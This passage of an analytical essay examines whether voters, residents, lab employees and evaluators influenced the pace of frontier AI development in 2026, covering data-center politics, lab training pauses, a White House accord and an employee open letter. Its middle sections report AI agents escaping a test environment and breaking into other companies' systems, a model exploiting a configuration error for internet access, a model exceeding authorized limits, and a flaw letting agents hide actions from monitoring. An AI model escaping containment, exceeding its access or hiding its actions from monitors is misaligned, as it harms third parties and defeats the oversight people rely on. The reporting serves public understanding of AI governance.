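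Texas is no easier to interpret. The Cato Institute reports that 57% of Texas voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, only one point above the national figure. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area and still voted Republican (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). If data centers were the most important issue for 3% of Texans, as in NBC's national poll, and all of them switched from Abbott to Hinojosa over the issue, the margin would move by six points, which could decide a close race. But Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that Abbott was losing by so much that it was hard to say a firmer stand would have saved him.

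The evidence from campaign ads is mixed. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding tech companies accountable in 136 races, with more than four times as many Democratic campaigns running them as Republican ones. The group campaigns against big tech companies, and its search terms included "surveillance" and "online safety" as well as data centers. Campaigns test their messages before paying for ads, so the ads show what candidates expected to work. But Reason notes that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, and suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, leaving Democrats little to attack. Democrats may also have used the issue most in the hardest races, where they would have done worse anyway.

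Abbott would probably have lost even if data centers had not been an issue. The issue could still have changed Texas policy, because by October both candidates for governor had promised some kind of pause. Whoever won, new projects faced restrictions that neither party's leaders would have proposed a year earlier. Hinojosa's victory made those restrictions stricter, even though many of her voters were mainly angry about prices or Trump.

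### After the vote

On November 5, after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell more than 5% by midday amid fears of data center moratoriums, according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says 'Communities' Should Decide* (2026). The article cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity.

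Trump wrote in August that communities without data centers would end up "backwards and poor". After the election, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that the White House wanted communities to decide, according to secondhand accounts of a television interview.

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027. She can probably extend Abbott's pause on her own, but she will need the legislature, where Republicans still control the Senate, to end tax breaks and give communities a say. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval. It also reports that on November 12 a majority of Texas senators signed on to a bill on cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax breaks. If it passes, its rules will take effect in September 2027.

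In Ohio, Governor-elect Amy Acton has proposed a conditional moratorium, and a group called Conserve Ohio wants a constitutional ban on data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. The number of signatures the group needs depends on turnout in the last race for governor, so record turnout in the midterms raised the requirement from about 413,000 to about 459,000. The group had roughly 150,000 in mid-November, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

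Infrastructure for America, an industry group, responded with a "Good Actor Pledge" in which its members promise to pay for their own power, use less water and tell communities what they are planning. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, hopes to persuade Ohio towns to lift their bans and has warned that the state could drive projects elsewhere (WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers*, 2026). TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that some developers had gone to court earlier in the year to overturn local decisions, with some success.

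### What the defenders can say

A defender of labs-and-states models can accept nearly all of this and still leave residents out of the model. Voters were angry about electric bills, water and corruption, and hardly any were trying to make frontier models safer or change the race with China. Data centers also do plenty of work unrelated to frontier AI. Half of the ballot measures were in one state, and some had little force. Projects with permits will mostly continue. New ones can move to a friendlier state or abroad, and the Cato Institute points to Google's plan to spend $15 billion on data centers in Malaysia. Elon Musk said after the election that data centers in space were looking appealing. The president can also veto bills from the new Democratic Congress. On this view, the midterms only raised the price of compute a little.

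The point about motives is partly right. CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good are more likely to oppose having a data center nearby, so the public doesn't separate the two issues entirely. More importantly, a lab that can't get power loses the same amount of compute whatever its neighbors' motives. Motives matter because they determine what would satisfy the neighbors. If people mainly object to their electricity bills, a company can pay for its own power plant and get its permit without making its models any safer.

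Gan's model, in which compute doubles every six months, allows a rough estimate of how long residents could delay a lab. A lab that lost a quarter of its compute, as if Texas's whole share of planned capacity disappeared and nothing replaced it, would be about two and a half months behind if growth then continued at the old rate. If it lost the full 45% in Goldman's estimate, it would be about five months behind. Both figures are probably too high, because existing data centers keep running and some projects would move. But restrictions that also slowed later growth would cause a longer delay.

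A delay of a few months could matter in a close race, even though it wouldn't prevent anyone from building superintelligence. If the restrictions affected all American labs about equally, they would barely change the gaps between those labs, but China would gain on all of them. A modeler could represent this by reducing America's lead, without adding residents as players.

The size of the reduction is hard to choose in advance. In November 2025, a modeler who listened only to Abbott and the White House would have expected no restrictions in Texas. Someone who followed local zoning fights might have made a better forecast.

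Residents also bargain, which is hard to represent with a fixed number. Hinojosa told CNN that she doesn't hate data centers, and that communities need to be able to walk away from a deal to get what they want. Her terms include union labor and an end to secrecy agreements. Austin Baurichter, an organizer of Conserve Ohio, says he doesn't want another shovelful of dirt moved for a data center anywhere. A company can accept Hinojosa's terms and build in Texas, but it has nothing to offer Baurichter, and if his amendment passes it will have to build its largest sites in another state.

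## Speed again: incidents, pauses and the White House Accord in 2026

Residents who keep a data center out of their county might delay a lab by a few months. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up a few weeks of training, though no resident, voter or court forced them to. These decisions directly test the speed argument, because the labs themselves were deciding how fast to build.

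### From the July incident to the November delay

In July, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic, which had disclosed less severe incidents of its own, said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

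In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to attack its defenses. The agents found flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on October 1. By the company's count, the pause lasted 11 days, which puts its start on September 20 (Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI didn't announce the restart until October 23.

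On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

Anthropic took a larger step later in the fall by delaying the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic will wait longer if its safety and security still aren't good enough in January.

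| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | Time | Formal part for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause some training after the July incident | OpenAI | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | None |
| Pause riskier training environments | Anthropic | Several weeks | None |
| Stop training the most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days | None |
| Set up a US–China incident channel and dialogue | Trump and Xi | Announced on September 25, after a state visit | None |
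| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Reported days before the planned month of release | None |
| Sign the White House Accord | Trump and six companies | 17 days after Amodei called for slower progress | External auditors |
| Delay pretraining | Anthropic | At least six weeks | None |

OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Those organizations had a stake in whether training restarted, but they had no way to object.

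METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI systems, came closest to having a say. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and reported several new weaknesses on October 22, three weeks after training had restarted. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. They could embarrass OpenAI by publishing their findings, but they couldn't stop it from continuing to train.

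### Why a lab might pause alone

The simplest race models predict that a lab won't slow down unless its rivals do. OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down briefly, and a model containing only labs can explain this if causing an accident would hurt a lab badly enough.

Suppose each week of delay costs a lab $500 million, and a two-week pause would cut its chance of a major accident from 10% to 5%. The pause costs $1 billion, so it pays for itself if the accident would cost the lab more than $20 billion. Much of that loss would come from people outside the lab, such as customers who leave, victims who sue and legislators who pass stricter laws. The lab could therefore pause mainly because of how it expects the public to react, before the public has done anything.

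The pauses may also have had nothing to do with outside pressure. A lab that can't contain its agents could lose its own models and data, which is reason enough to stop and repair the defenses. OpenAI gave that reason for its September pause. No published document or admission shows that either company paused because it feared customers, voters or campaigners, so there isn't enough evidence to call the pauses an anticipated reaction.

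The pauses also disrupted the companies less than the word suggests. Both kept releasing new models, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Amodei still considers six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Actualno cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day he announced the delay. One day's trading proves little, but if a lab can slow down without losing much, the prisoner's dilemma is weaker than in most race models.

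### The accord and the hotline

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Amodei, Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and several other technology executives attended the meeting but didn't sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

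Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Technical controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

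The third layer gives outsiders their only formal role. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. The companies will set standards themselves at regular meetings. Unions, consumer groups and state officials have no role.

The accord doesn't limit how fast a lab may go, so Gan's model predicts that the race will continue. Trump had already rejected a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The accord much more closely resembles the first step of a plan Amodei had published on September 12, under which outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had committed to that step on its own, and Altman had promised to match it, so the two leading labs had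 already offered most of what the accord calls for from them.

Trump may have wanted to look responsible about AI five weeks before the midterms. The companies may have hoped a voluntary accord would reduce the demand for laws. Earlier that month, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) had called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all". But nobody involved has said that voters or campaigners were the reason for the accord, and the incidents had given both sides other reasons to sign.

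The dialogue with China began even more simply. On September 25, after Xi's visit to Washington, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks, with the next exchange due by November. The incident channel came out of a meeting between two presidents, although more inclusive talks were already under way. Brookings (2026) describes a UN meeting in Geneva in July, the first session of a global dialogue on AI governance for all 193 member states.

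A labs-and-states model explains this well. Two rivals that both fear an accident have good reason to set up a hotline, since it takes little effort and neither has to slow down to use it. They would find it much harder to agree on the pace of development. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times had called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance.

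### What the July letter changed

Lab employees had asked for something more ambitious in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers wrote that competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone, which is much the way a race model describes the problem.

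akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, contains 1,134 signatures. The total passed 1,200 by the next day and 1,300 by September. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi gives an early count by Andrew Trask, who estimated each company's staff size from LinkedIn. By that rough measure, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The July signers made no threats, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave in November 2023.

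Much of the evidence suggests that the letter expressed what the labs' leaders already wanted. On June 4, nearly eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism. Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Employees were in a very different position in 2024, when current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation by companies like their own (South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

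The letter wasn't purely the work of executives, though. On the first day, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signers, signed anonymously. Some may dislike publicity, but the proportion suggests that many employees still thought signing could hurt them.

In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training "partly in response" to these concerns among staff. The article doesn't quote anyone at either company saying so. In OpenAI's case, the timing counts against the claim, because within about a day of the letter's publication Altman was blaming the July incident for a pause. The letter also asked for tools to slow the whole industry, which is different from one company pausing to fix its security.

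Amodei's explanation supports the same conclusion. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the July incident had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. His description of the incident links to METR's investigation. That link is the best evidence that a civil society organization influenced the debate about pace, though METR's role was to supply information to people who already had the power to act. It isn't clear that METR was pivotal, since OpenAI had published its own account.

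The letter may also have shown each lab what people at the others thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, became more optimistic about humanity's choices, largely because of the letter. If an outside expert learned something from it, executives at rival labs may have too. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause often depends on each side trusting the other to pause too, and a signature from a rival's chief scientist is some reason for trust. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the letter, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported his essay soon after he published it. But most of that reassurance came from the senior signers, whom a labs-and-states model already counts as part of the lab.

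Employees may have more influence when they choose where to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies then become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates might praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and a modeler can represent it with a parameter that raises a reckless lab's hiring costs.

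### Warnings in November

By November, some employees wanted more than tools for a future slowdown. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a growing gap between how powerful the models were and how well people could control them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that some of them thought new training should stop, and that employees feared their leaders would put profit ahead of safety.

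Amodei announced Anthropic's delay six days after that report, but the warnings probably didn't cause it. Pretraining should have started in November, so Anthropic had probably decided to postpone it before the report appeared. It had also been moving staff into safety work for months. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and that no security incident had prompted it. The same employees may have argued for the delay privately inside the company, but nobody has documented that.

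Politicians reacted to the employees' warnings at once. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year. Some proposals were already much harsher than anything the labs had suggested. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions a Democratic congresswoman's call to ban superintelligence and Bernie Sanders's proposal of 20-year prison sentences for people who develop it.

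The election may therefore have influenced Amodei's November essay, which proposed principles for federal legislation a month before Democrats were due to take control of Congress. Actualno presents the essay as part of Anthropic's preparation for that change. A company that expects strict rules has reason to suggest some it can accept. But Amodei had asked for slower progress in September, before anyone knew who would win, and Anthropic had supported regulation for years. The election gives him a motive for the timing of the proposal and perhaps for its details, but it isn't evidence that he would otherwise have opposed the rules.

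### A rule that makes time

In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). He wants regulation, but in September he made the speed argument himself, saying that because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, companies should set standards voluntarily while legislators work (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

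The November proposal would give the slow institutions more time. A lab that trained a frontier model much more capable than the last one would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a government agency could extend the wait. Officials could also block training, internal use or release if the risks were unacceptable. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work.

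Fourteen days is long enough for the lab's own researchers to study a model, but too short for most outsiders. Within ninety days, a court could act and Congress could hold a hearing. Judge Lin suspended the government's blacklisting of Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. Voters would usually still have to wait for an election. But outsiders could only use the time if they knew what the lab had built, so the rule depends on disclosure.

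The evaluators inside the labs are supposed to help with that. thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI haven't fully kept their promise of employee-like access, because giving it is expensive and the companies have intellectual property to protect. The accord calls for an auditor without specifying how much the auditor may see.

OpenAI could have waited for METR and Redwood to verify its repairs before it restarted training in October. Waiting alone would have put it at a competitive disadvantage, but a legal waiting period would apply to all American labs. It wouldn't bind Chinese labs, which is why Amodei supports both slower progress in the United States and tighter controls on chips.

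### If labs need fewer people

If workers have more influence than other outsiders when decisions are quick, it matters how long they will keep it. Two works from 2025 argue that ordinary people will lose influence over institutions that no longer need their labor.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the broader argument that people could lose influence even if no AI system tries to seize power. They say economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies need employees and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Once AI does those jobs better or more cheaply, each company and ministry has its own reasons to use it. People can keep their votes and still lose influence, because whoever profits from AI can spend the money on shaping laws and opinion. Losing influence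 in one area then leads to losing it in others.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need a productive population to tax, so it has less reason to pay for schools or tolerate criticism. Drago and Laine expect powerful companies and governments to treat people similarly once AI provides most of their income. They think companies will first stop hiring for entry-level jobs, then replace people at higher and higher levels.

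Lab employees may be among the first to find out whether this is true. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. In September it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If that trend continues, a threat to resign like the one OpenAI employees made in 2023 will soon be much less frightening.

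The share of code measures volume, and a short change that determines what a model learns can matter more than thousands of routine lines. The research figure includes only work that Claude led under human supervision, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic could dismiss a quarter of its researchers. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, and no outsider has confirmed the results. Anthropic had some reason to publish impressive numbers because it was about to sell shares.

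Even accurate numbers wouldn't be enough to determine employees' leverage, because it depends on how close the race is as well as on how much of the work they do. *AI 2027* imagines a lab running at half speed without its human researchers. At that speed, a two-month walkout would put the lab one month behind, which would be a serious loss if rivals were only a few months apart but a trivial one if the lab were two years ahead.

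The labs also seem to need people most for the work that slows them down. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Its 14-day wait is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model. As long as a lab doesn't trust its AI systems to check one another, it can't easily replace the people who check them. But there may be few of these people, and a company can buy the loyalty of a small group more cheaply than that of its whole staff.

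Employees also have influence because of what they know, and that influence may shrink too. Anthropic has begun to require that its most sensitive models run on computing clusters that few people can access. This makes the models harder to steal, but it also leaves fewer employees who could warn the public about something they had seen. Evaluators with real access to the models could partly replace those employees.

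### Votes don't depend on jobs

Voters are in a stronger position than employees. Retired people produce little that a government can tax, yet few politicians would dare to cut their pensions. The right to vote comes from the law, so people who lose their jobs to AI still have that right. Leicht expects them to vote against AI more readily, which suggests that automation could strengthen voters for a time even as it weakens workers. Residents may also gain influence, since a lab that replaces its researchers with AI needs more chips and more places to put them.

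Kulveit and colleagues have a serious answer, which is that a vote matters because officials carry out the result and police and soldiers obey the winner. On this view, voters' power depends indirectly on those people's labor. If AI systems did their jobs and answered only to a president or a company, a government could ignore an election with less fear that its own staff would refuse to cooperate.

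That would require far more automation than using AI to write a lab's code. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that governments adopt new technology slowly, which leaves time to pass laws about who controls it. Drago and Laine themselves cite Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has used the money largely for its citizens' benefit. On that reasoning, lab employees who want binding rules should press for them while their labs would still suffer if they left, something the 1,300 signers of the July letter haven't yet tried.
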